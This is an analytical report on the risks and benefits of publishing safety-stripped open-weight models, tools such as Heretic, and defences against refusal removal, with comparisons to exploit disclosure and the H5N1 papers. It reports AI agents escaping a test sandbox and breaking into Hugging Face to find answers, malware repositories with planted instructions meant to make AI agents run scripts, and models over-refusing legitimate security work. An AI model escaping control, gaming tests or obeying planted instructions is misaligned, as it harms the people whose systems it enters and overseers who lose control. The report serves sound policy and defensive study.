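LBC gives two accounts of how the seller got the model. It reports that he removed the guardrails himself, but also quotes the organisation's director as saying that he "took one" of the copies whose safety controls were already gone. If he removed the guardrails himself, he probably used a published method or tool. If he took a copy, he already had most of the product and added only a persona and a payment page.

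### Attacks and prosecutions

There appears to be no publicly documented attack or prosecution in which investigators tied the crime to a safety-stripped model. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI was used as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths and involve at least 11 AI tools, but the case count doesn't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots.

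In the better-known cases, the attackers used ordinary chatbots or programs that the authorities didn't name. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) describes two from that year. The man who exploded a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The main suspect in the bombing of a California fertility clinic had researched explosives with an unnamed chat program.

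The absence of stripped models from this list is only moderately reassuring. Investigators in the California case had records from the chat application. A model that runs offline leaves no such records with a company, so the police would have to find it on a seized computer and recognise that it had been stripped. Ordinary chatbots also have far more users, so they would make up most of the list even if stripped models were more dangerous per user. Convictions come months or years after the conduct, and the easiest removal tools are only about a year old.

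If an attacker can get useful answers from a guarded chatbot, the attack doesn't require a stripped model, and publishing one adds less risk than its compliance score suggests. It still adds some, because someone running a model privately has no provider who could report them and doesn't have to disguise the question.

A stripped model might also do harm by encouraging its user, even if its information is inaccurate. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, told Michigan Public that he worries more about this than about the information the models provide, because some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise. In the October benchmark, an abliterated Llama that was asked to help with a fake terrorist charity called it "a clever and concerning plan". An isolated person might find that persuasive. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence so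 far consists of example outputs, and no study has examined its effect on users.

Serious harm from stripped models is likely enough to worry about, especially in fraud and sexual exploitation, where much of the work is writing that a compliant model can do. But nobody has traced a particular death or a measurable rise in crime to a stripped model. The evidence doesn't support publishers who say that no harm has happened, or critics who present compliance rates as casualty estimates.

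### Harm to people who download the models

Some people who download these models are victims themselves. In November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious contents. 黃 (2026) reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, that the attackers first posted clean models advertised as uncensored, waited for people to download them, and added the malicious contents on 26 November. At least one had a name imitating the work of a well-known maker of abliterated models.

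In two of the repositories, the attackers attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, a part that the software for running models doesn't read. They also changed the model's chat settings so that every reply began with a command that would extract and start the program. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Chatting with the model could not infect a computer unless the user ran the command. The other three repositories contained hidden instructions meant to get AI agents with control of a computer to download and run a harmful script without the user's help.

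People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face took them down two days later. The number of victims is unknown but probably much lower, because many of the downloads may have happened while the files were still clean and the first trap worked only on people who followed a strange instruction.

Malware also spreads through repositories that don't offer stripped models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes how attackers copied the page of an OpenAI privacy tool in May 2026 and used the copy to spread password-stealing software. The fake page showed more than 200,000 downloads, though The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that the attackers had inflated the figure. Only one of six related repositories was labeled "uncensored".

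Stripped models may still be an unusually effective way to spread malicious files, because their users are used to downloading from anonymous accounts. People who run a removal tool on the original developer's weights don't have to trust a stranger's checkpoint, but they do have to trust the tool.

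## What good does each kind of release do, and could less be released?

A risky release can still be worth making if it does enough good and no narrower release would do the same. Papers, tools and finished models help different people, many of whom could get what they need from a more limited release. The table gives rough judgements, assuming that researchers and institutions are willing to identify themselves.

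| Form of publication | Main benefit | Who gets it | Would a narrower release deliver it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | A warning, and a target for better safeguards | Developers, governments, researchers | The warning, yes; better safeguards need the detail |
| Research code | A way to check the result | Researchers | Mostly, if the authors share it on request |
| Automated tool | A strong standard attack for testing safeguards; fewer refusals on any model the user picks | Researchers; private users | For researchers, yes; for anonymous users, no |
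| Altered checkpoint | A fixed model for testing detectors; a willing model for security and counter-terrorism work | Researchers, security teams, police | Mostly, through vetted access |
| Compressed copy | Private use on modest equipment | People without large servers | Often, since a compressed copy of the ordinary model may do |
| Hosted service | Access without equipment, under an operator who can intervene | Security teams, the public | Yes, with identity checks |

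### What defenders gain from a published method

Publishing a removal method warns developers and governments that refusal training may not survive the release of a model's weights. The warning needs little detail. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues gave it by reporting how often their modified model refused and how much the modification cost. Michigan Public reports that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models hosted by NCITE in late April 2026, and that one of them called it frightening. The demonstration did not require anyone to post a model online.

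Defenders need more than a warning to build better safeguards, and Arditi and colleagues gave them something specific to protect by tracing refusal to a single direction. By 2025, several groups were working on defenses, and Young reviews their results. One group trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model against simulated removal, which cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Another spread the refusal signal over more of the model's answer, after which abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in unprotected models.

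Work in 2026 has been more ambitious, with mixed results. In *INSEP*, a J.P. Morgan paper, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that abliteration targets. They compared their defence with six others on eight models. After an attack with Heretic, an undefended 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.85 out of 1 for harmful compliance, while a copy with their defence scored 0.17. Each of the other six defences did worse overall than no defence on at least one model, and some seemed safe only because they had made the model incoherent or evasive. However, the largest model tested had only 14 billion weights, and the tests did not include attackers who retrain the model.

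In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and Smith plant a false signal for the attacker to remove. A developer can add this decoy to a finished model without retraining it. Young reports that it cut the success rate of an attack with Heretic from 88.7% to 18% on one Llama model, but Russinovich reports in *Fool's Gold* (2026) that an attacker who adapts to the decoy brings the rate back up to 65%. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), Truong disguised the refusal signal instead. On a Gemma model, this raised refusals after abliteration by about 15 points, but the rate of harmful answers hardly changed and the model became less useful.

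Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes the attacker will succeed in removing refusals, so the defence trains a model to behave normally until someone strips it and then to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. In seven of eight models, 51–90% of the stripped model's answers to hazardous requests contained an error that an automated judge considered fatal to the procedure. A human expert's stricter marking suggests that the true gain over undefended models is about half what the judge reported. Attackers who combined 64 answers recovered a fully usable procedure for about 8% of prompts on one model and more than 60% on another. The errors can also create new dangers, since 6.9% of the false answers were potentially more hazardous than a correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models.

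These papers are good evidence that publishing the method led to defensive research, but weaker evidence that it has made anyone safer. None of the defences can protect weights that people have already downloaded. Russinovich's defence fails if a clean copy of the original model is public, so it suits only new releases. Microsoft had not released a model that uses it. Young points out that defences built around a refusal direction may lose value as removal tools stop relying on one.

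Arditi and colleagues probably could not have helped defenders without also helping attackers, because the signal defenders needed to protect was the same one attackers needed to remove. They could more easily have withheld the code, since a specialist could rewrite it in a few weeks. Withholding it would have slowed attackers a little but made the result harder for other researchers to check, and it is unclear which effect would have mattered more.

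The automated tool, Heretic, also helps defenders test their defences. In the J.P. Morgan tests, one rival defence looked strong against simple abliteration, with a harm score of 0.16, but scored 0.60 against Heretic. A researcher who had tried only the simpler attack would have overrated it. This is a real benefit of sharing a strong tool widely, but perhaps only a few hundred people need it for this purpose, and they could have asked Weidmann for a copy.

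### Researchers who kept the altered weights private

Several groups have published their results on refusal removal without the safety-stripped models they made along the way.

Lermen and colleagues wanted developers to treat retraining as a core part of the risk assessment before releasing weights. They supported that argument with refusal counts and did not need to distribute their retrained model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues also chose not to distribute the retrained model from *BadLlama* (2023), which reported a similar result for a smaller Llama 2-Chat model.

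*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in 2025. OpenAI staff trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. They concluded that the added risk was small enough to release the ordinary models, and did not release the dangerous versions. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't fully check it without the dangerous versions' weights.

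The J.P. Morgan team released neither its defended nor its attacked models, but it published its finding that several existing defences barely work, which might help an attacker choose a target. Brugere and colleagues reasoned that withholding the finding would leave people relying on safeguards that fail. Russinovich published training code and numerical results, withheld the altered models and the hazardous text, and reserved some material for vetted researchers. Russinovich acknowledges that nobody can repeat the exact training runs from the public code alone.

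Young, by contrast, posted 36 of 46 altered models openly. One reason is that models rebuilt from saved settings on other hardware came out slightly different, so a reader needs the original weights to check the published scores. The other is that researchers who design detectors and defences benefit from testing against the same fixed models.

Both reasons are sound, but they apply to researchers, and most people who download a model from Hugging Face are not checking a paper. Young also argues that similar altered models were already public for nearly all the base models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, for which Young found no public abliterated version. Young put those five models behind a form that records each requester's contact details and approves everyone automatically. Publishing them added the most to what was already available, and the form does almost nothing to limit access,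 as Young acknowledges. Approving requests by hand would have given researchers the same benefit, though it would have required some tedious correspondence.

Withholding weights has hindered research less since 2024, because another laboratory can make a similar model for a few dollars. For the same reason, it does less to stop attackers who have the skill to make one themselves, but it still hinders people who can load a model and can't make one.

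### Who needs a model that doesn't refuse?

Security staff have the best-documented complaint about refusals. They study attacks to stop them, so their questions often look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems in a national competition. The models refused or deflected 12.2% of all requests, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. Students who said they were authorised got more refusals, possibly because attackers often say the same.

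The three models in that study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious, refused 19.5% of requests, while Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, with its refusal training intact, refused 6.6%. A defender could have avoided about two-thirds of Claude's refusals by switching to Llama, and stripping Llama could have removed at most the remaining third.

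Removing refusals may also be a poor way to get good security help. In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) suppressed refusal in small open models and then gave them legitimate tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. The average score on these tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with unrelated harmful requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Training the models on examples of authorised security work raised the score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 0.13. David and Gervais withheld these models too.

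The models had at most 3 billion weights and there were only ten harmful requests, so these effects could easily differ in size in larger models. The tasks were also purely defensive. A tester who has to build a working attack on a client's system may face many more refusals and might gain more from removing them. For ordinary defensive work, though, a specialised model looks considerably better than a safety-stripped one.

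Moderators and counter-terrorism researchers, by contrast, need to see what a dangerous user would see. Noam Schwartz told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors, and Samuel Hunter said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Tech Against Terrorism had to run abliterated models to measure how they behave. These uses are worthwhile, though part of the work exists only because other people have published stripped models. Few organisations do this work and they are easy to identify, so they could apply for access or make the models themselves.

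Private individuals are harder to serve through a narrower release. Somebody writing a violent novel, or asking a frank question about drugs or sex, may get a refusal that protects nobody. They have no employer to vouch for them, and having to prove their identity could be worse than the refusal. They can use a public tool or checkpoint immediately, without giving any information about themselves.

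Two of the things these users want, however, privacy and fewer needless refusals, don't require removing every refusal. Any open-weight model can be run privately on one's own computer, stripped or not. Reducing needless refusals does require changing the model, but most of these users would be satisfied with one that discusses drug use frankly and still declines to help with a nerve agent. David and Gervais's specialised models suggest that this kind of selective change is possible, at least in security work. Most uncensored models on offer don't attempt it, and a publisher who cites needless refusals as the reason for releasing one hasn't justified removing the other refusals.

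### What the Hugging Face incident proves

The most widely cited example of refusals harming a defender comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the safety guardrails on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests.

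Staff then ran the analysis on their own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on site.

Other accounts support the main facts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face said in its later technical report that these models had "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models by the time the two companies made contact. Still, the description of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

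GLM-5.2 was almost certainly not safety-stripped. The disclosure names Z.ai's standard release. Citing the later report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies the model more exactly as a compressed copy published by the chipmaker Nvidia. Compression leaves refusal training in place, and neither account mentions any attempt to remove refusals.

The incident is therefore strong evidence for having a capable open-weight model ready before an attack, and some evidence for having compressed copies too. It hardly supports publishing safety-stripped models or the tools that make them, because an ordinary model was enough.

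An ordinary open model can succeed here because some of the obstacles in commercial services are outside the model. CNA's July report *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block such work. A downloaded model doesn't come with measures of this kind, so its user doesn't have to remove them. GLM-5.2 may also refuse fewer cybersecurity requests than its American competitors. A future open model with stricter refusals could block a defender's work, which would make the argument for removing those refusals stronger than it was in July.

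Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded more broadly on X that defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His company was more careful in its disclosure, which says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advises defenders to vet a model they can run themselves.

### Weidmann's case for letting anyone remove refusals

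Weidmann defends Heretic on grounds other than security work. He told NPR that an AI model processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. His main objection was that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he said produces "a stifling intellectual climate". He also feared that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, the present distribution of power will become permanent.

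Refusals might matter more than other private decisions about content, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. If a bookshop won't stock a title, the reader can go elsewhere. But people increasingly use AI models to read, write and think through problems, so a rule shared by a few similar companies can affect what millions of people find easy to think about. Those people didn't vote for the rule and can't inspect it. The company that wrote it can still run the model without refusals and choose which customers may do the same. If this arrangement turns out to be unjust, the people it disadvantages will have weaker tools for contesting it than the people it favours have. Nobody knows in advance which forbidden questions will turn out to be important, so a tool that lets each adult decide is safer than trusting any committee.

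On this view, a tool is worth more than a collection of models because it still works if a host deletes the collection. Weidmann was planning ways to keep Heretic available if that happened.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports the argument. Private companies' rules blocked a legitimate defender in an emergency, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access only afterwards. People can fairly dislike a system in which a victim needs a supplier's permission to investigate a break-in.

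But much of what worried Weidmann is a reason to release open weights in general. Developers in several countries publish capable models with different refusals, and Hugging Face avoided one company's rules by using another company's model. This competition reduces any single developer's control without giving everyone a model that will help with anything. It doesn't fully address his worry, because those developers may all refuse the same harmless question.

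The search-engine comparison also understates what a model does. Unlike a search engine, which finds existing documents, a model can adapt an answer to the user's situation, correct the user's mistakes and keep going through a long conversation.

The argument about power is weaker than it first appears, because Heretic works only on models with public weights, which excludes the most capable ones. The largest open models need servers that most people can't afford. Stripping refusals therefore does little to help an ordinary person challenge a government or a large company, but it gives fraudsters real leverage over their victims. It also doesn't free the user from the developer's influence. Young cites work by Ju-Chun Ko in which abliteration removed a model's refusals but not its bias about Taiwan.

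Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that governments should require safeguards even though people can remove them, and that a ban on dangerous models could apply to the hosting sites and cloud companies most users rely on. If elected governments set the limits, the complaint about a few unaccountable companies is much weaker, though Weidmann would presumably have trusted governments no more than companies. MacCarthy's proposal would also work better for very large models, which need rented servers, than for small ones that people already have on their laptops.

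These replies don't refute the claim that adults should be able to ask harmless questions without a company's approval. That claim is a good reason to want fewer needless refusals and a choice of models, but a much weaker reason to publish a tool that removes every refusal, including the refusal to help with a bomb.

### Vetted access and hosted services

A provider can also give selected people access to a less restricted model without releasing the weights. OpenAI runs a trusted access programme for security work, and CNA reports that OpenAI had added Hugging Face to the programme by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American companies should move towards this kind of controlled access instead of abandoning safeguards.

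The timing shows a weakness of vetting, because a company can't wait days for approval during a break-in. According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Diana Kelley complained that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way past the guardrails. OpenAI's programme suggests that her claim was too broad, though the programme would not have stopped Anthropic's models from refusing. Kelley recommended keeping a vetted model on the company's own machines as a backup. Even if Hugging Face had been vetted in advance, it could not have kept its stolen credentials in-house while using a hosted model, because the provider receives whatever the customer submits.

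Vetting also favours organisations that look respectable to an American company. A large bank will probably pass, while an independent researcher in Lagos may not. Providers could reduce this problem by accepting references from universities or national security-response teams, but they can't remove it without weakening the vetting.

Abliteration.ai offers access with much less vetting. The company sells use of open models with their guardrails removed, including versions of GLM-5.3, through a web page or the customer's own software. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the service is aimed at people who simulate attacks or test AI agents, and the company's co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors. Customers can add moderation with their own rules. The company says it is working on preventing violence,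 but it has not introduced robust identity checks.

Like any hosted service, Abliteration.ai could monitor for dangerous requests and close accounts. This reduces harm only if the operator does it, and closing an account achieves little when the customer can open another under a new name. The service also removes the remaining technical skill needed to use a safety-stripped model.

So a hosted service with weak checks could be worse than a posted checkpoint in one respect, because it could reach people who couldn't run a model themselves. With strong checks, it could serve most professional testers at much lower risk. SC Media reports that some security firms find the uncensored models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to retrain existing models for their own purposes. Retraining fits what David and Gervais found, and it doesn't require anyone to offer a stripped model to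 the public.

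## What do security research and biology show about publishing working tools?

Security researchers have argued for decades about how much to publish when they find a software weakness, and biologists had a shorter version of the same argument over bird flu in 2011 and 2012. In both fields, researchers can describe something dangerous without handing over a working version of it. Computer security also has figures on what attackers do after each kind of release.

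### How security researchers disclose a flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner didn't intend, such as reveal stored passwords. Someone who finds one can publish the details immediately (full disclosure), or tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fixed period (coordinated disclosure). That period is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK*, a review of AI's role in finding flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

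Supporters of full disclosure say it lets users protect themselves at once and pushes slow companies to act. Opponents point out that attackers read the same post. The pressure seems to work, since *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, cites research in which disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' repairs (patches). Coordinated disclosure keeps much of that pressure, because the publication deadline holds whether or not the company has finished the patch.

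Under either custom, the finder also has to decide whether to release code. Proof-of-concept code demonstrates that a flaw is real. An attack kit collects many working exploits in a common format, so its user can pick one from a list without writing any code. Metasploit is the best-known kit. Professional testers use it to check whether they can break into a client's systems, and its defenders say criminals have such tools anyway. Its critics say it lets people attack systems they don't understand. The dispute over Heretic is much the same, since Heretic also lets people use research without having to understand it.

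Proof-of-concept code takes more work to use than its name suggests. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 470,921 public reports that describe how to trigger a flaw, most of them with code. On average, the reports lacked about 30% of the information a reader needs, often mundane details such as which version of the software to install. Eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 of the flaws and succeeded with 28% by following the reports directly. When they combined several sources and had help from a language model, they reached 78.7%. So even when a publication includes code, using it can still require most of the skill it would take without the code.

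### Flaws with public exploit code attract more attacks

Few vulnerabilities get public exploit code, but when they do, it usually appears quickly. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, about 4%. The median time to publication was two days, though a few late exploits raised the mean to 91 days. They measured when code became available, not attacks.

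In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues followed 25,159 software vulnerabilities for a year each. Their research is behind a free service, also called EPSS, that estimates which flaws attackers will use next. Attackers exploited 3.7% of all the flaws, 16.5% of those with proof-of-concept code, and 37.1% of those with an exploit in Metasploit or one of two similar kits. Some of the gap reflects the kind of software involved. After allowing for the software's maker, the type of flaw and the amount written about it, the odds of exploitation were still about 4.5 times as high for flaws with proof-of-concept code and about 7.4 times as high for flaws with a kit exploit.

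This is the best evidence that a ready-made tool matters more than a demonstration. But the same figures imply that at least about half of the exploited flaws had neither kind of code in the collections the researchers checked. Attackers often work without public code or get it from places researchers don't look.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the system. It reports that in December 2022, sensors recorded attempts to exploit 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module. The paper's totals put the figure for all known flaws at about 4%. However, the sensors also counted failed attempts and could not distinguish criminals from professional testers, who are Metasploit's intended users. The researchers think testers account for little of the activity, but they had no reliable way to check.

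Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, exploitation happened an average of 98 days earlier. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix, and commissioned the analysis from an outside research firm.

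### How much of this did the code cause?

These correlations would exist to some extent even if public code had no effect, because attackers and exploit writers both prefer flaws that are easy to use and sit in popular software. Sometimes the attacks also come first and prompt a researcher to write a demonstration. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examined flaws in the products of thirteen large US organisations and found that 57% of the exploited ones were already under attack on the day they became public. Code that appeared afterwards can't have started those attacks, though it may have brought in more attackers.

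Kenna tested whether early exploit code helps defenders and found that it doesn't seem to. Organisations took about 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploit came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Warnings that would let security software recognise the attack also arrived later when the exploit came first. This is useful evidence against a common defence of early release. But Kenna's claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift is too strong, because flaws with early exploits may have been more attractive to attackers from the start.

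Poor records can also create a false link between publishing exploit code and attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 40% of the entries marked as exploitation in one dataset were actually publications of exploit code. After the correction, the number of flaws listed as exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Anyone who had used the original data to test whether publishing code leads to attacks would have counted some publications as attacks.

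Two studies come closer to isolating the effect of publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. The data covered 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary for the LSE Business Review. With full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham take the earlier end as a sign that defenders also reacted faster, and they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

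Mosk's study is something like a natural experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Their disclosures and the number of their flaws with public exploit code both rose by two-thirds or more relative to other large firms. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. The figures rule out a doubling but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets from whatever is public.

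The studies suggest that public code affects which flaws attackers use, and how soon, more than how many attacks they carry out. That would explain why Kenna found a large difference between flaws with and without public code while Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in the total number of attacks. Safety-stripped models may follow a similar pattern, since many applications share a few well-packaged ones. If so, the first easy-to-use model for a new kind of task could matter much more than another general-purpose one.

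Mirai, by contrast, was a finished criminal program that took over internet-connected devices in 2016. SecurityWeek reports that copycat versions appeared after its source code became public. Reverse causation is much less of a problem here because the copycats derived from the released program, but it is unclear how many of their makers would otherwise have attacked with something else.

Defenders can use exploit code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns public proof-of-concept code into rules for spotting the same attack in a company's logs. For 33 of the 37 flaws in its test set that already had a published rule, the first rule came out a median of 22 days after the code. A defender with this system could have used the code to create rules during those three weeks, although attackers could also have used it then.

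### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is the best-known case in which a written description was itself dangerous. In late 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers. According to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each introduced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans.

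The board recommended that the journals leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. Healio (2012) reports that it judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". The government endorsed the advice and passed it on to the two teams and to the journals, *Science* and *Nature*. The board had once considered asking for similar cuts to research on the 1918 flu virus but decided against it.

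Fouchier replied by stressing how hard it would be for people without high-level training to recreate his team's work, according to HCPLive's *Advisory Board Recommends Withholding Bird Flu Research Details*. A critic quoted in Zimmer's *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill* went further, saying that plans for a nuclear weapon might help a terrorist build one but that Fouchier's finding "doesn't enable anything except more experiments". CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, called full details of flu research essential for public health.

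Both teams then revised their papers to clarify the results, and the board reviewed them again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Because a third of the board still objected to Fouchier's paper after reading the clarified version, the reversal is weak evidence that the original worry was mistaken.

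Fouchier and the board could both have been right about skill. Very few people could have repeated the experiment, but one of them might have been enough to cause a pandemic. Those few already had the training and the laboratory, so their main barrier was the missing information, which the paper would have supplied. A high skill barrier is therefore much less reassuring when a single capable reader could do enormous harm.

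Refusal removal is different in two ways. First, people with the skill to use a paper on it could already remove refusals by retraining a model, so the paper saves them time and money but gives them no new ability. Second, most of the plausible harm, such as fraud and sexual exploitation, grows with the number of people involved, so a publication that reaches many unskilled users matters more than one that helps a few experts. The exception would be a stripped model that could give real help with a biological weapon, because even a few extra users would be alarming.

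The comparison is also incomplete, because posting a stripped checkpoint corresponds to sending out samples of the virus, which the board was not debating. Biologists can publish a method while keeping the product in a secure laboratory because living samples are hard to copy and move, but a public checkpoint can be copied and shared as easily as the paper.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on why fields differ

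In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Many critics of the decision borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

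On their account, a publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and wouldn't have had it otherwise. The same conditions hold for defenders, but defenders also need a solution that exists and is easy enough to distribute. Software tends to meet these two extra conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

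The case for publishing is weaker in their other examples. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make such a virus more dangerous may do little to protect people from it. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing such a method was normal in his field.

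Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that are hard to change. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. A software update can't stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, so their analysis is not a complete case for secrecy.

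They also explain that a publication most helps people who can use it but couldn't have worked it out themselves, so scientific insight helps strong researchers while code helps weaker ones. They expected published weights to help people who couldn't afford to train a model. Stripped models mostly help people who lack the skill to alter a model, because the alteration itself costs so little.

Shevlane and Dafoe also make a more contentious recommendation. They would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and exclude the common argument that a release does little harm because similar work is already out or somebody else would soon publish the same thing. This would rule out one of Young's reasons for posting altered models, which was that similar ones were already public. The rule makes good sense for a profession whose members might follow it. It is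 less convincing for refusal removal, because more than a thousand accounts post models and most of their owners answer to no professional body or journal. One researcher's restraint may still influence other researchers, but probably not these account owners.

### Patches, downloads and what carries over

Software flaws and refusal removal differ most in what happens after publication. A patch can close a software flaw, and the exploit becomes less useful as more computers install the patch. Nothing comparable happens to a stripped model that people have already downloaded.

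Patching is slower than this contrast implies. Jacobs and colleagues' 2023 paper cites research showing that the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Kenna found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Even in security, where disclosure works best, it therefore leaves many people exposed for a long time.

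Still, companies that install a patch protect themselves, so they have a reason to do it eventually. People who run a stripped model wanted the refusals gone, so they have little reason to install a safer version, and the potential victims can't install it for them because they have no access to the computer. This difference in motive seems more important than the difference in speed, because better update systems could make patching faster but would not persuade someone to give up a model they chose on purpose.

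It also weakens the case for a waiting period. If Arditi and colleagues had given Meta 90 days' notice of their finding, Meta could at most have tried to protect its next release, and even the defences available in 2026 only partly work. Advance notice would be more useful to a developer that is about to publish weights and could still delay. *FLARE-AI* notes that the existing disclosure system has little precedent for many flaws in AI systems.

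The security customs are becoming harder to maintain. They rely on flaws being hard to find, so that nobody else is likely to discover the same one during the waiting period. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed silence ended. Linux maintainers now ask people who find a bug with a language model to treat it as already public.

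Two lessons from security research and biology still apply. The skill needed to use a publication affects who can use it, as the difference between proof-of-concept code and attack kits suggests. The value of a warning also depends on whether its recipients can act on it. By these standards, the 2024 paper on refusal looks fairly defensible, an automated tool is harder to defend, and a ready-to-use stripped model is harder still.

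The gap between a description and a tool may be narrowing, however. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on web browsers within hours from public patches alone. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 did something similar for six releases of Firefox. A patch can therefore now serve as instructions for an attack, and patches are often public before the flaw is announced, by a median of 18 days among the 26,803 flaws examined in *PoCEvolve* (2026).

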